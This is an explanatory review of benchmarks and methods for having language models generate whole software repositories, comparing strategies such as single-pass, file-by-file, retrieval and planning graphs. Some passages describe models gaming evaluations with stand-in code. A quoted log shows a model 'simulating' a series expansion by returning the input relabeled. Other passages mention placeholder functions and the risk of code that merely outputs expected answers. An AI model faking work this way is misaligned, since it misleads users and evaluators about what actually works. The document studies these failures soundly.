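# Repository-Level Code Generation: How Well Language Models Build Whole Software Projects from Requirements

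## What it means to generate a whole repository, and how the result is scored

In repository-level code generation, a large language model writes a complete software project from a requirements document, which can run from one paragraph to hundreds of pages. Another person should be able to install and use the resulting software. Most research on the subject dates from 2024 or later, and its scores are hard to compare because studies give the model different starting material and grade the result in different ways.

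A repository is the folder that holds a software project. It contains the source files that make up the program, configuration files that control how the program builds and installs, and a list of dependencies, which are packages by other programmers that the project uses. Many repositories also contain tests and documentation. A source file can use a function from another file by importing it by name, but the import works only if the other file is in the expected place and defines a function with that name.

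HumanEval, introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), tests whether a model can write a single function. It has 164 hand-written Python problems, each of which gives a function's name, its inputs and a short description, and the model fills in the body. *RealBench* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the target code averages 11.5 lines and that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, passes 92.7% of the tests. *CodeS* (Zan, Yu and colleagues, 2024), the first paper to state the task of turning a description into a repository, argues that this task differs in kind from writing a function. The description is longer but vaguer, the code is far larger than the description, and the model has to decide which files should exist and how they fit together.

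Suppose one file of a to-do program defines a function that takes a task's title and due date, and a second file calls that function with only the title. Each file looks correct by itself, but the program crashes when it reaches the call. A function's name, inputs and return value make up its interface, and a large repository has hundreds of interfaces to keep consistent. Code with sound logic can also fail because its files don't form a package that Python can import, a common failure on *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of Python libraries.

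Long projects are harder because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. The requirements, the code so far and the error messages must all fit within this limit, called the context window and measured in tokens (words or fragments of words). Some studies call the model once, or once per file, and keep whatever it writes. Others use an agent, a model that works in a loop, running commands, editing files and reading the results before its next step. The software around the model, called the scaffold, provides its tools, manages its memory and determines when it stops. An agent's score therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold.

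### Three tasks under one name

Researchers use "repository-level" for three tasks that differ in how much of the software exists before the model begins. *CodeTeam* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them. The least demanding is completion, where the repository exists but a line or a function is missing. *Web-Bench* (2025) describes one example, RepoBench, as having three subtasks in Python and Java: finding the relevant code elsewhere in the repository, completing the missing code, and doing both in sequence.

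Changing an existing repository, by fixing a bug or adding a feature, is more demanding. The best-known benchmark for this is *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which contains 2,294 bug reports and feature requests from 12 popular Python projects, along with the edits that human developers made in response. The model receives the report or request and the codebase, and must write its own edit. An attempt succeeds only if all the associated tests pass. These include the tests that failed before the human edit and passed after it, and a median of 51 others per task that check existing behaviour.

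The codebases average 438,000 lines, far more than a context window of the time could hold, so a search program chose relevant files to put in the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Claude 2, the best model in that first test, resolved 1.96% of the problems in October 2023. Its rate fell to 1.22% when the limit on retrieved code rose from 13,000 tokens to 50,000. *SWE-bench* itself was partly at fault, because it contained vague problem descriptions and overly specific tests, according to *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024). OpenAI and the SWE-bench team later issued a cleaned-up version, SWE-bench Verified.

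Although those codebases are large, the human fixes change an average of only 32.8 lines in 1.7 files. *SWE-Dev* (2025) criticizes benchmarks of the period for such small edits, many of them under 40 lines, and uses larger features as its tasks.

From-scratch generation begins with an empty workspace. Wang and colleagues write that methods that do well inside a given structure often fail when they have to create the file tree, interfaces and dependencies themselves. This claim is based on their reading of the literature and they do not measure it, but it is enough reason not to treat a bug-fixing score as evidence about building new software.

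The word "incremental" has different meanings in different papers. In *RealBench* it means that the model writes a new repository one file at a time, while Wang and colleagues use it for adding a feature to an existing repository. More specific terms avoid this confusion. In single-pass generation, which *RealBench* calls "holistic", the model produces the whole repository in one output. File-by-file generation uses one model call per file. In feature-by-feature development, a program grows through successive requests.

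### How researchers build a benchmark

Researchers usually build benchmarks for from-scratch generation from existing software. They pick an open-source project with a good test suite and check that its own code, the reference implementation, passes. They then write a requirements document that describes what the project does, and give the agent that document and an empty workspace, without the original code. When the agent stops, the researchers copy its files into a clean container, an isolated environment with known software versions, and run the original tests there. Without the clean container, a program might work only because of something the agent had installed while writing it.

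The strictest designs use hidden tests, which the model cannot see while it works, so it cannot write code that merely produces the expected answers. Because the tests are hidden, the requirements document has to specify names, inputs and outputs in great detail. The tests call functions by name, and a good library with different names would fail nearly all of them. Such a benchmark therefore measures how well a model builds to a precise specification, and is less informative about how it would handle a customer's rough idea. Few studies vary the requirements document. *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026) does so for five Python libraries, to find out how each kind of instruction affects cost, correctness and the structure of the result.

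Using public software also risks contamination, meaning that a task's original code may be in the model's training data. Chen and colleagues wrote their problems by hand because their model had trained on a large part of GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Writing whole repositories by hand is rarely practical, so Zan and colleagues chose projects created from August 2023 onwards, and the *RealBench* team chose projects from after December 2024. This prevents contamination only for models trained before those projects appeared, so it becomes less effective as newer models are released.

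Building such benchmarks used to take a lot of skilled labour. In October 2026, *BenchMeUp* described a system that builds software-engineering benchmarks from a written specification. Across four kinds of task, 180 of the system's 198 instances met all the criteria, compared with 10 of the 200 that a general-purpose agent built.

### Pass rates and solved rates

The test pass rate is the share of tests passed, averaged over repositories. The fully solved rate is the share of attempts that pass every test. If three generated repositories with 100 tests each pass 100, 90 and 20 tests, the test pass rate is 70% and the fully solved rate is 33%. If each had passed 70 tests, the test pass rate would still be 70%, but the fully solved rate would be zero.

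Real results can look much like that second case. Wang and colleagues tested seven ways of organising the work on 104 library tasks, running each method five times per task. They used Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model (anyone can download and run it) released in August 2026. The best method passed 48.24% of the tests on average, but none of the seven fully solved a task in any of its 520 attempts.

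The same experiment shows how the choice of denominator can inflate a score. In 85 of those 520 attempts, the testing tool collected only part of the test suite, and every test it collected passed. Dividing by the number of collected tests would give all 85 repositories a perfect score, but none passed the full suite, and their average score against it was 64.16%.

A third number, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. Kulal and colleagues used it in 2019, and Chen and colleagues later introduced a steadier way to estimate it. They generate n attempts, count the c correct ones and compute 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the n are all wrong. With ten attempts of which two are correct, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is 78%. Codex, the OpenAI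 model in that paper, solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. In work on repositories, "pass@1" commonly means that a single attempt passed every test, so it is the same as the fully solved rate.

### Tests and other judges

Tests are the most common way to score a generated repository because they are easy to repeat and their results don't depend on a grader's taste. They check only the code they run, which in *RealBench*, for example, is 79.76% of the lines in its repositories. A passing test is also no evidence that the code is secure or easy to maintain.

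If the original program still runs, researchers can give it and the generated program the same inputs and compare the outputs. The model can organise its code however it likes because the comparison tests only behaviour, and only on the inputs the researchers chose.

Software with a graphical interface needs to be evaluated by using it. *You Don't Know Until You Click* (2025) presents RealDevBench, a set of 194 from-scratch tasks, half of them concerned with display, and grades the results by automated testing through the graphical interface. An agent that clicks through an application in a browser can catch a dead button that no unit test covers. It can also misread the screen, so its verdicts need checking in a way that test results do not.

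People and models can also grade by reading. For *RealBench*, one programmer checked a machine-written summary of each generated repository, and another compared it with the true requirements and design and gave it a mark from 0 to 4. Such ratings cover things that tests miss, such as whether the architecture follows the plan. In *E2Edev* (2025), Liu, Huang and colleagues argue that subjective ratings have no basis in established engineering practice and make assessment unreliable. They instead break the requirements into small parts and test each one with scripts that imitate a user's actions.

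### From text similarity to execution

The oldest way to grade generated code is to compare its text with a reference solution. BLEU, a score borrowed from machine translation, counts the short sequences of words the two share. Chen and colleagues argued against it in 2021 because the same behavior can be coded in countless ways, and a wrong program may differ from the right one by a single character. When they computed BLEU for Codex's answers, the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily, and the incorrect ones often scored higher. Running the code became the standard way to grade single functions.

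When researchers moved on to whole repositories, they went back to scoring by similarity for a while. *CodeS* (March 2024) introduced a method that drafts a repository as a series of sketches, along with a benchmark called SketchEval. The benchmark contains 19 Python projects and uses each project's README file (its introductory page) as the requirements document. Its score, SketchBLEU, gives equal weight to four comparisons with the original repository. The first counts shared word sequences, the second does the same but weights them, the third matches the tree of folders and code structure, and the fourth matches how data flows through the functions. Because the score measures only resemblance to the original, a generated repository can score well even if its program doesn't start.

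DevBench, also called DevEval, appeared the same month and did run the code. *Prompting Large Language Models to Tackle the Full Software Development Lifecycle* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) splits the work on 22 small repositories in four languages into design, environment setup, implementation, acceptance testing and unit testing. The Python repositories averaged 276 lines. The benchmark used a model to judge the designs and the reference project's tests to check the implementation. Each stage began from correct inputs, so a model that produced a bad design still received a good one to implement. GPT-4-Turbo passed 3.0% of the acceptance tests and none of the unit tests on its first try. After one round of feedback from running the code, it passed 8.9% of the acceptance tests and 4.2% of the unit tests.

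*Commit0* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, December 2024) took 54 real libraries, emptied the body of every public function and deleted the private ones. The agent received the library's documentation, the remaining files and the tests, which it could run as often as it liked. The file layout and the function signatures (names and inputs) were already in place, so the agent had much less to design than it would in an empty workspace, although the paper describes the task as writing a library from scratch. Even on the 16 easier libraries, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, passed only about 17% of the tests with its first draft and 26% after revising its code in response to test failures.

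That 26% is the average of the libraries' individual pass rates. Across all the tests in the same run, the model passed 1,138 of 10,398, or 11%. This figure is lower because one library, babel, has more than half of the tests, and the model passed none of them. The model fully solved none of the 16 libraries.

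## All at once, file by file, or with retrieval: a controlled comparison

Generating a project file by file keeps each output shorter than generating it all at once, but every file has to work with the others. *RealBench* (Li et al., July 2026) tested both approaches, along with a third in which the model also sees related files it has already written. Each model worked on the same projects, with the same requirements and tests, under all three strategies. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of the strategy, which comparing scores from separate studies cannot do.

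### The projects and their design diagrams

The benchmark contains 61 Python projects on 20 popular topics, such as databases and security. Li and colleagues sorted them into four levels by size, from under 500 lines of code to over 2,000. For each project, an experienced programmer took the requirements from the README file, or wrote them from the code if the README had none, and a second programmer checked the result.

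The model also receives a two-part design in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard notation for describing how software fits together. One part is a package diagram, which shows the project's modules, the functions and classes each module offers to the others, and which modules import which. For a to-do program, it might show that the display module imports the storage module, which offers a function for adding tasks.

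A class diagram describes each class, a unit of code that groups data with the functions that work on it, called methods. It lists each class's data fields, the inputs and return type of every method, a short description of what each method does, and the links between classes. Python also allows functions outside any class, so the researchers grouped those into "service classes" to include them in the diagram. The model reads both diagrams as structured text.

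In a real project, someone would draw these diagrams before the code existed. For RealBench, an analysis tool called Understand extracted them from the finished reference implementation, and people then corrected them. The models therefore built from a design that was known to work and named every interface. Their scores measure how well they implement a design but give little information about how well they would create one.

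Programmers wrote about 50 tests per repository, with some help from GPT-4o and the projects' existing tests. Some tests check what a single function returns, while others call several methods of a class in sequence and check the final state. A repository can pass some tests even if parts of it are broken.

The six models date from 2024 and 2025. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are closed models, available only through their developers' services. DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-235B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model specialised in code, are open-weight. Three of the six came out in April or May 2025, when the oldest of the projects had been public for months, so their training data may include some of the projects. Such overlap would have raised the scores, which are still low.

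For each project and strategy, a model produced one answer by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Unlike the agents in most newer benchmarks, it could not run its code or see error messages, so the results describe only first drafts.

### The three strategies step by step

In single-pass generation, one prompt contains the requirements, the diagrams and an instruction to write the entire project. The model marks where each module begins and ends and adds the imports between them.

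In file-by-file generation, the model is called repeatedly until it has covered all the classes. The paper describes each call as based on the requirements and the design, and it mentions earlier files only for the retrieval strategy. If the requirements and the design are the full input, the model writes its fifth file with only the design's description of the first four, and the files will be consistent with each other only if they all follow the class diagram.

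*JavaBench* (2024) had compared similar strategies on a smaller scale, for the methods inside a Java class. Models wrote the methods independently of each other, all in one pass, or one by one in a set order. RealBench's file-by-file strategy, as Li and colleagues describe it, is closest to writing the methods independently.

The retrieval strategy also writes one file per call, but adds existing code to the prompt. Li and colleagues first turn the design into a graph in which each file is a point and each import is an arrow. The graph has no loops, so the files can be written in an order that respects their dependencies. Before the model writes a file, the system finds the already written files linked to it by an import and adds their code to the prompt, along with the requirements and the design. In the to-do program, the prompt for the display module would include the code of the storage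 module.

Here the design specifies which code is relevant, whereas many retrieval systems have to infer this by comparing texts. However, the retrieved files sometimes made the prompt longer than the model's context window. The researchers then cut code from the front, so the model saw only part of what it was supposed to use.

### How the best strategy changes with size

The last three columns of this table give the test pass rate, averaged over the six models. A standalone function is one that depends on no other code in the project.

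| Size in lines | Repositories | Mean lines | Mean files | Standalone functions | Single-pass | File-by-file | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: under 500 | 14 | 259 | 2.9 | 70.6% | 25.48% | 21.79% | 21.76% |
| Level 2: 500 to 1,000 | 17 | 846 | 6.2 | 36.9% | 7.30% | 6.33% | 5.66% |
| Level 3: 1,000 to 2,000 | 20 | 1,338 | 3.6 | 45.2% | 16.38% | 23.88% | 15.85% |
| Level 4: over 2,000 | 10 | 2,363 | 22.6 | 26.2% | 5.81% | 13.36% | 11.40% |

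Single-pass generation does best on the two smaller levels and file-by-file generation on the two larger ones. Li and colleagues recommend switching from single-pass to file-by-file at about 1,000 lines. They suggest that single-pass generation works less well for large projects because models have difficulty writing long, coherent outputs.

On the larger projects, levels 3 and 4, all six models tested scored higher when they generated code file by file than in a single pass. The gains varied widely. At level 4, Claude Sonnet 4 gained 0.8 percentage points, GPT-4o gained 2.0, and DeepSeek-V3 gained 12.4, rising from 2.21% to 14.62%.

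The advantage of single-pass generation on small projects is less certain. At level 1 it depends on DeepSeek-V3, which passed 43.13% of the tests in a single pass and 17.18% file by file. The other five models averaged 21.95% in a single pass and 22.71% file by file. At level 2 the two strategies are less than one point apart. However, the human graders' marks for how well each repository met its requirements do support an advantage on small projects. At level 1, single-pass generation averaged 2.60 out of 4, compared with 1.43 for file-by-file generation. At level 4, file-by-file generation scored higher, with 1.50 compared with 1.12.

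The 1,000-line figure is also less exact than it looks, because it is the boundary the researchers drew between levels 2 and 3. They didn't test one project at different sizes, and the levels differ in more than length. Level 2 scores lower than level 3 under every strategy, although its projects are smaller. Level 2 projects have more files on average and fewer standalone functions than level 3 projects, so more of their code has to fit together. This can't be the whole explanation, since level 4 has far more files and still scores higher than level 2 when the model works file by file. With 17 projects in a level, a few unusually hard ones may also have lowered level 2's average.

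Small samples matter most at level 4, which has ten projects. Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest there with retrieval, at 21.33%, compared with 15.11% file by file. A single project could account for this apparent exception to the recommendation, since raising one project's pass rate from zero to 62% would produce the same 6.2-point difference. Each model wrote each project only once per strategy, so we can't tell whether the exception would recur.

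### Code that exists, code that runs and code that works

Li and colleagues also measured two steps that come before passing the tests. The completion rate is the share of the design's classes, methods and functions that the model wrote at all. The execution pass rate is the share that ran without crashing. Averaged over models and levels, single-pass generation had a completion rate of 64% and an execution pass rate of 37%, but the repositories passed only 14% of the tests. File-by-file generation completed 83% and had an execution pass rate of 52%, and its repositories passed 16% of the tests.

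Writing file by file added about 20 points to completion and 14 to execution, but fewer than 3 to the test pass rate. Most of the extra code did not do what the tests required, though much of it ran.

At level 4, the models failed in different ways. In a single pass, GPT-4o wrote 92% of the components and 81% ran, but it passed only 13.5% of the tests, so correctness was a bigger problem for it than length. DeepSeek-V3 wrote 45% of the components, and 4% ran. The two Qwen models also left out more than half of the design. These three models may have ended their answers early, which could explain both the missing components and the large gains they made when they worked file by file, with shorter outputs.

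The error logs are consistent with this. Of the errors behind failed tests, 54.3% were assertion errors, in which the code ran but gave a wrong result. In one project, a function returned nothing instead of a serial number plus one. Another 14.3% were type errors, which often arise when a function's inputs differ from what the caller expects, for example because the model renamed an input, changed its type or left out a default value. Errors that stop Python from reading the file, such as bad syntax or indentation, made up 9.1%.

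Other failures concern the project as a whole. In one repository, two modules imported each other, so the program could not start. Some functions had the right name and inputs but contained only a placeholder that did nothing. The requirements for one project specified a tool for inspecting the text and metadata stored in a database, but the model wrote a tool for creating and deleting collections, with no inspection feature. A model that could run its code would have detected the startup failure, but the missing inspection feature would have been harder to detect because it would not cause a crash.

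### Differences between the models

Averaging the four levels for each model gives these test pass rates:

| Model | Single-pass | File-by-file | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.67% | 16.40% | 14.85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.62% | 17.51% | 18.10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.84% | 10.10% | 11.72% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19.39% | 15.83% | 19.38% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.45% | 19.47% | 5.31% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 11.48% | 18.73% | 12.66% |

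The paper reports a best average test pass rate of 19.39%, which is DeepSeek-V3's score in a single pass. Qwen3-235B scored slightly higher when it wrote file by file, and DeepSeek-V3 with retrieval was 0.01 points lower, so the three are effectively tied. There is a larger discrepancy for execution, where the paper gives 45.00% as the best average but Claude Sonnet 4's file-by-file results average 63.15%. These discrepancies don't change the main finding that no model with any strategy passed even a fifth of the tests on average.

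Closed models had no clear advantage. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest average over the three strategies and Gemini 2.5 Flash the lowest. Qwen3-235B has more than thirty times as many parameters as Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, but the smaller model did about as well with two of the strategies and better with the third. Li and colleagues think the smaller model's specialisation in code may be the reason.

The choice of strategy mattered much more for some models than for others. The best and worst strategies are about 1.5 points apart for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, but 14 points apart for Qwen3-235B. *JavaBench* mentions a similar earlier finding that strategies for writing a class affect open and closed models differently.

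This also changes the conclusion about retrieval. Li and colleagues conclude that retrieved code hinders generation, because the average over all models and levels is 13.67% with retrieval and 16.34% for file-by-file generation without it. They suggest that the models handle long inputs poorly, and they saw models merge the retrieved and new code into one module, against the design. But the two Qwen models account for the whole deficit. The other four average 16.01% with retrieval and 14.96% without it. Retrieval seems to have badly hurt two models, one of them small, and made little difference to the rest.

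As of December 2026, no rerun of RealBench with 2026 models appears to exist. Its scores describe models from 2024 and 2025 and should not be taken as scores for current ones. It is also unknown whether the strategies would still rank in the same order. The two models that wrote nearly complete repositories in one pass gained little from splitting the work, so the benefit may shrink as models get better at long outputs, but nobody has tested this on the same projects.

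### What the class diagrams contribute

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment without the class diagrams, giving the models only the requirements and the package diagram. They compare this to the practice of agile teams, who design less in advance and keep lighter documentation. The average test pass rate fell from 13.74% to 6.34% in a single pass and from 13.67% to 6.24% with retrieval. It fell most in file-by-file generation, from 16.34% to 3.60% according to the paper's text, though the results in its table average 4.11% rather than 3.60%.

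Part of the loss was unavoidable, because the tests call methods by name but the package diagram names only what each module offers to the others. The experiment therefore combines the effects of giving the models less guidance on how to build the program and less information about what the tests would call.

Removing the class diagrams also reversed the ranking of single-pass and file-by-file generation at levels 3 and 4, where file-by-file had won. Single-pass generation now led by 11.25% to 6.13% at level 3 and by 4.95% to 1.62% at level 4. The change was clearest in GPT-4o, whose file-by-file score at level 4 fell from 15.48% to 2.15%, while its single-pass score fell only from 13.51% to 12.04%. Claude Sonnet 4 showed almost the same pattern.

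This fits the description of file-by-file generation as separate calls that share only the requirements and the design. A model that writes everything in one output can reuse the method names already in it, but separate calls rely on the class diagram to keep names consistent. Without the diagram, each call produces its own names. The advice to build larger projects file by file therefore depends on having a detailed design. With these models, a user with only a rough description would have done better to ask for the whole repository at once.

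Retrieval should make up for some of the missing detail, because the earlier code shows which names the model used, and it did so to a limited extent. Without class diagrams, retrieval beat file-by-file generation on three of the four levels and on average, but it did no better than a single pass.

### Why retrieval works differently in an existing repository

Most research on retrieval for code concerns repositories that already exist. Tao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, reviewed 152 papers and defined the task as changing a given repository. The search component, or retriever, can match exact names, count shared words, or follow a graph of which functions call which. It can also use dense retrieval, which converts the request and each piece of code into lists of numbers, or embeddings, and finds the code whose embeddings are closest to the request's.

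Results in this setting are more favourable, but not always. *Can Language Models Replace Programmers for Coding?* (Liang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) presents RepoCod, a benchmark of 980 tasks from 11 popular Python projects, which average 2,610 files each. Each task removes the body of one function, and the model must write it again from the function's name, inputs and description. The answer counts only if it passes every relevant test, an average of 314 per task. About half of the tasks involve code from other files.

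Liang and colleagues compared two kinds of retrieval, by shared words and by embeddings, with showing the model the rest of the current file, the one the function came from. Of ten models, five did better with retrieval and five with the current file. CodeLlama-7B, a small open-weight model, solved 10.7% of the tasks with word-based retrieval and 5.7% with the current file, while DeepSeek-V2.5 solved 27.0% with the current file and at most 20.7% with retrieval. GPT-4o solved about 27% in all three settings, and its best score, 27.4%, was the highest of any model. It solved partly different tasks in each setting, so each supplied some information that the others lacked.

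The content a system retrieves can matter more than whether it uses retrieval at all. In *TICoder*, Nan, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared seven retrieval methods on tasks that add one function to an existing project. On DevEval, a set of 1,825 Python tasks (not the DevBench benchmark, which is also called DevEval), DeepSeek-V3 solved between 20.60% and 36.54% of the tasks, depending on which of the six earlier methods it used. Two of the weaker methods divided the repository into chunks that could split a function in two. A simpler method that retrieved whole functions reached 31.95%.

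The paper's own method, TICoder, reached 43.29%. A model first turns the requirement and some test cases into a plan of at most five steps, then scores and revises the plan. For each step, the model drafts a short piece of code, and the system looks for an existing function whose description resembles the step and whose code resembles the draft. The system also finds places in the repository that call this function and adds them to the final prompt as examples of how to use it.

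Retrieval accounts for only part of TICoder's lead. In a separate run with GPT-4o mini, TICoder solved 31.01% of the DevEval tasks. The score fell to 27.78% when Nan and colleagues removed the test cases from the final prompt, and to 29.97% when they removed the usage examples instead. They did not test the models without retrieval, so their results rank the methods but don't measure how much retrieval itself helps.

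Two of their models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, are versions of models tested in RealBench, so weaker models are unlikely to explain why retrieval looked worse there. A more plausible reason is the quality of the retrieved code. In an existing project, people wrote that code and it passes its tests, whereas in RealBench the model had written it only minutes earlier. Only 38% of the components ran with the retrieval strategy, and a new file can inherit mistakes from the broken code it builds on.

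The retrieved code also gave the RealBench models less new information. When a model adds a function to a project with thousands of files, retrieval is the only way to show it which existing functions it could use. The RealBench models already had the name, inputs and purpose of every function in the class diagram, so the retrieved files mainly added the functions' inner workings and made the prompt much longer. *JavaBench* avoided such long prompts by reducing related classes to their method signatures. Without the signatures in the class diagrams, retrieval did better than file-by-file generation, which supports this explanation.

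The two settings also differ in the code available. Liang and colleagues found that models did better when given functions similar to the one they had to write than when given the functions that the correct answer calls. A large, old project contains many similar functions to imitate, while a half-written repository has few. RealBench also selected files by their imports, which provides dependencies rather than similar functions.

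More context is not always better, even in existing projects. *Specification Portability Across LLM Development Agents* (2026) contrasts two code completion systems. RepoCoder alternates between retrieval and generation, and it outperformed models that saw only the current file. Repoformer is trained to decide when to retrieve, based on evidence that irrelevant retrieved code can make completions worse. Gains in correctness also may not extend to other qualities. In tests of five models, *RealSec-bench* (2026) found that retrieval can make code in existing repositories more correct but does almost nothing for its security.

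Tao and colleagues describe a shift from a fixed retrieval step towards agents that decide which files to open as they work. These agents cost more to run and can fill their context with irrelevant material. Agentless, a simpler system with a fixed sequence of steps, achieved competitive results on existing repositories at a much lower cost.

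## Experiments with explicit plans and teams of agents

Models tested on RealBench did better on large projects when they wrote one file at a time, but only with a detailed design that researchers had extracted from finished code. Several systems have the model write its own design before any code, and some divide the work among agents with different roles. Testing whether these methods help requires running the same model with and without them, on about the same amount of computing. Most comparisons use the same model but do not match the amount of computing.

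### Sketching the files before the code

CodeS, the 2024 method that came with the SketchEval benchmark, works in three steps. First, a model reads the README and writes a tree of folders and files, noting which files import which. For each file, it then writes a sketch with the imports and function definitions but leaves the functions empty. Finally, it fills in the functions one at a time. The prompt for each function includes the sketches of the files that the current file may import, which give the names and inputs the model has to match.

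Zan and colleagues compared this with asking the same model for the whole repository at once. CodeLlama-34B, an open-weight model from 2023, scored 49.3 out of 100 for similarity to the original projects with sketches and 17.0 without them. CodeS had a much smaller advantage over other organised methods. With GPT-3.5, it scored 47.6, while ChatDev, in which agents play company roles such as chief executive and programmer, scored 45.1. ChatDev did better on the five easy projects and worse on the harder ones. Its repositories never exceeded 8 files or 842 lines, while those from CodeS reached 25 files and 7,334 lines.

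The file tree was the hardest part of a large project to generate. When Zan and colleagues gave CodeLlama-13B correct inputs at every step, the similarity score for its file trees fell from 77 on easy projects to 49 on hard ones, while the score for its function bodies fell only from 71 to 67.

Zan and colleagues also had 30 students build two projects with different coding assistants. The three students who built a board game with GitHub Copilot, which suggests lines and functions, took 1.6 hours on average, while the three who used a fine-tuned version of CodeS took 1.9 hours. The groups are too small to rank the tools.

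### A plan in the form of a graph

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RPG*, argue that plans written in ordinary prose are ambiguous and become inconsistent over a long project. They propose a Repository Planning Graph, in which each point is a feature, a file or a module, and arrows show how data flows and what has to come first. Their system, ZeroRepo, builds the graph and then writes the code from it. Suppose someone asks for a library that analyses household spending:

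1. **Features.** ZeroRepo searches a tree of about 1.5 million software capabilities for ones close to the request, and also samples parts of the tree it hasn't visited. Over 30 rounds, a model keeps the relevant features and adds missing ones. Here they might include reading a bank statement, adding up each month's spending and drawing a bar chart.
2. **Modules and files.** The model groups the features into loading, analysis and reporting modules. Each module gets a folder, and each feature gets a place in a file.
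3. **Data flow and interfaces.** The loading module will pass a list of transactions to the analysis module, which will pass monthly totals to the reporting module. The model defines a shared transaction class with a date, an amount and a category. It then writes the name, inputs, return type and description of every function, leaving the body empty.
4. **Code and tests.** ZeroRepo follows the arrows, so the loading module comes first and the reporting module last. For each function or class, the model writes tests from the description, writes the code, and has up to eight rounds to fix it. Further tests check that the modules work together.

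The fields of a transaction are settled before the model writes the analysis code. This should prevent the mismatched inputs that cause many of RealBench's type errors.

### What ZeroRepo scored on RepoCraft

Luo and colleagues built a benchmark, RepoCraft, from six well-known Python projects: scikit-learn, pandas, sympy, statsmodels, requests and django. They paraphrased the names and descriptions to make it harder for a model to recall the originals; requests, for example, became "HttpEasy". A model that knows these libraries well may still recognise them.

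The system receives only a high-level description and chooses its own function names, so the original tests can't run unchanged. For each of 1,052 tasks taken from those tests, OpenAI's o3-mini searches the generated repository for a matching function, votes on whether it is the right one, and rewrites the test to fit it. The pass rate is the share of tasks whose rewritten test succeeds. The original projects pass only 81.0% of tasks under this procedure, so that is the practical ceiling. Coverage is the share of the original's documented feature categories that have at least one match in the generated project.

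| System | Model | Coverage | Pass rate | Mean lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev | o3-mini | 18.3% | 2.6% | 410 |
| OpenHands | o3-mini | 22.0% | 5.1% | 292 |
| Paper2Code | o3-mini | 21.7% | 6.0% | 548 |
| ZeroRepo | o3-mini | 81.5% | 69.7% | 23,977 |
| ZeroRepo | Qwen3-Coder | 75.1% | 57.3% | 36,941 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.2% | 33.9% | 10,587 |

OpenHands is an open-source coding agent, Paper2Code is a fixed pipeline for turning research papers into code, and Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. The paper's headline result is ZeroRepo's 36-point lead over Claude Code, which ran a different model. When every system ran o3-mini, ZeroRepo led the next best system by 64 points. ZeroRepo also beat Claude Code when humans, rather than o3-mini, graded a sample of 100 tasks, with a pass rate of 62% against 33%.

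However, ZeroRepo was allowed far more work than the ordinary agents. Those agents received up to 30 prompts asking whether anything was missing, and could stop early by answering that the work was complete. ZeroRepo used 30 rounds just to choose features. With o3-mini, its plans then contained almost 900 functions and classes per project, each with its own debugging rounds. Luo and colleagues report no costs. An agent that stops after 292 lines can't pass tests drawn from all of django, so much of the gap probably reflects how long each system kept working.

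The paper's ablations, which remove one part of a system at a time, don't show what the graph contributes to correctness, because neither reports a pass rate. Without the tree of 1.5 million capabilities, coverage on the scikit-learn project was 87.2% after 30 rounds instead of 95.7%, but it reached 97.9% after 40, so the tree speeds up planning but isn't essential. In the other ablation, the graph reduced the number of steps needed to find the relevant code, for example from 13.3 to 6.2 in integration testing. *Closing the Loop* (2026) is better suited to measuring the graph's contribution because it keeps ZeroRepo's code-writing stage and changes only the plan, which is either a graph or plain documentation. But its graph comes from an existing repository, so it tests how well a model follows a good plan, not whether the model can make one.

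### Why size and coverage are weak evidence

Luo and colleagues' ZeroRepo produced versions of the requests library with more code to read and maintain than the real one but no more working features, although they present the size of ZeroRepo's repositories as an achievement. The real library has 2,793 lines and passes 72.3% of its tasks. ZeroRepo's version has 6,192 lines and passes 64% with o3-mini, and has 15,559 lines and passes 54% with Qwen3-Coder.

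Coverage has two weaknesses. One matching feature is enough to cover a whole category, so a single regression method could count for all linear models. For systems that produce a structured plan, the features come from the plan rather than the finished code, so a feature can count before it works.

A log in the paper's appendix shows how this can happen. The task was to write a class for symbolic mathematics, including a method that expands an expression into a series. To "simulate" the expansion, the model wrote a method that returns the original expression labeled as a series. Such a method adds lines of code and matches a planned feature, but it doesn't compute the series.

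### An independent rerun with newer models

Chen, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Repo0*, repeated the RepoCraft comparison with GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. They removed hints about file structure and interfaces from the task descriptions. Each method planned the repository in its own way, and then all used the same process for writing, testing and repairing the code. The experiment therefore isolates the plan much better than the original did. These are the pass rates for the three projects in the main paper:

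| Model and method | requests | statsmodels | django |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini: mini-SWE-agent | 4.1% | 0.0% | 37.0% |
| GPT-5 mini: Paper2Code | 24.7% | 4.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5 mini: planning graph | 31.5% | 77.9% | 47.3% |
| GPT-5 mini: Repo0 | 51.0% | 85.5% | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2: mini-SWE-agent | 21.9% | 2.7% | 10.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2: Paper2Code | 4.1% | 49.6% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2: planning graph | 61.6% | 39.3% | 46.5% |
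| DeepSeek-V3.2: Repo0 | 78.1% | 69.0% | 74.1% |

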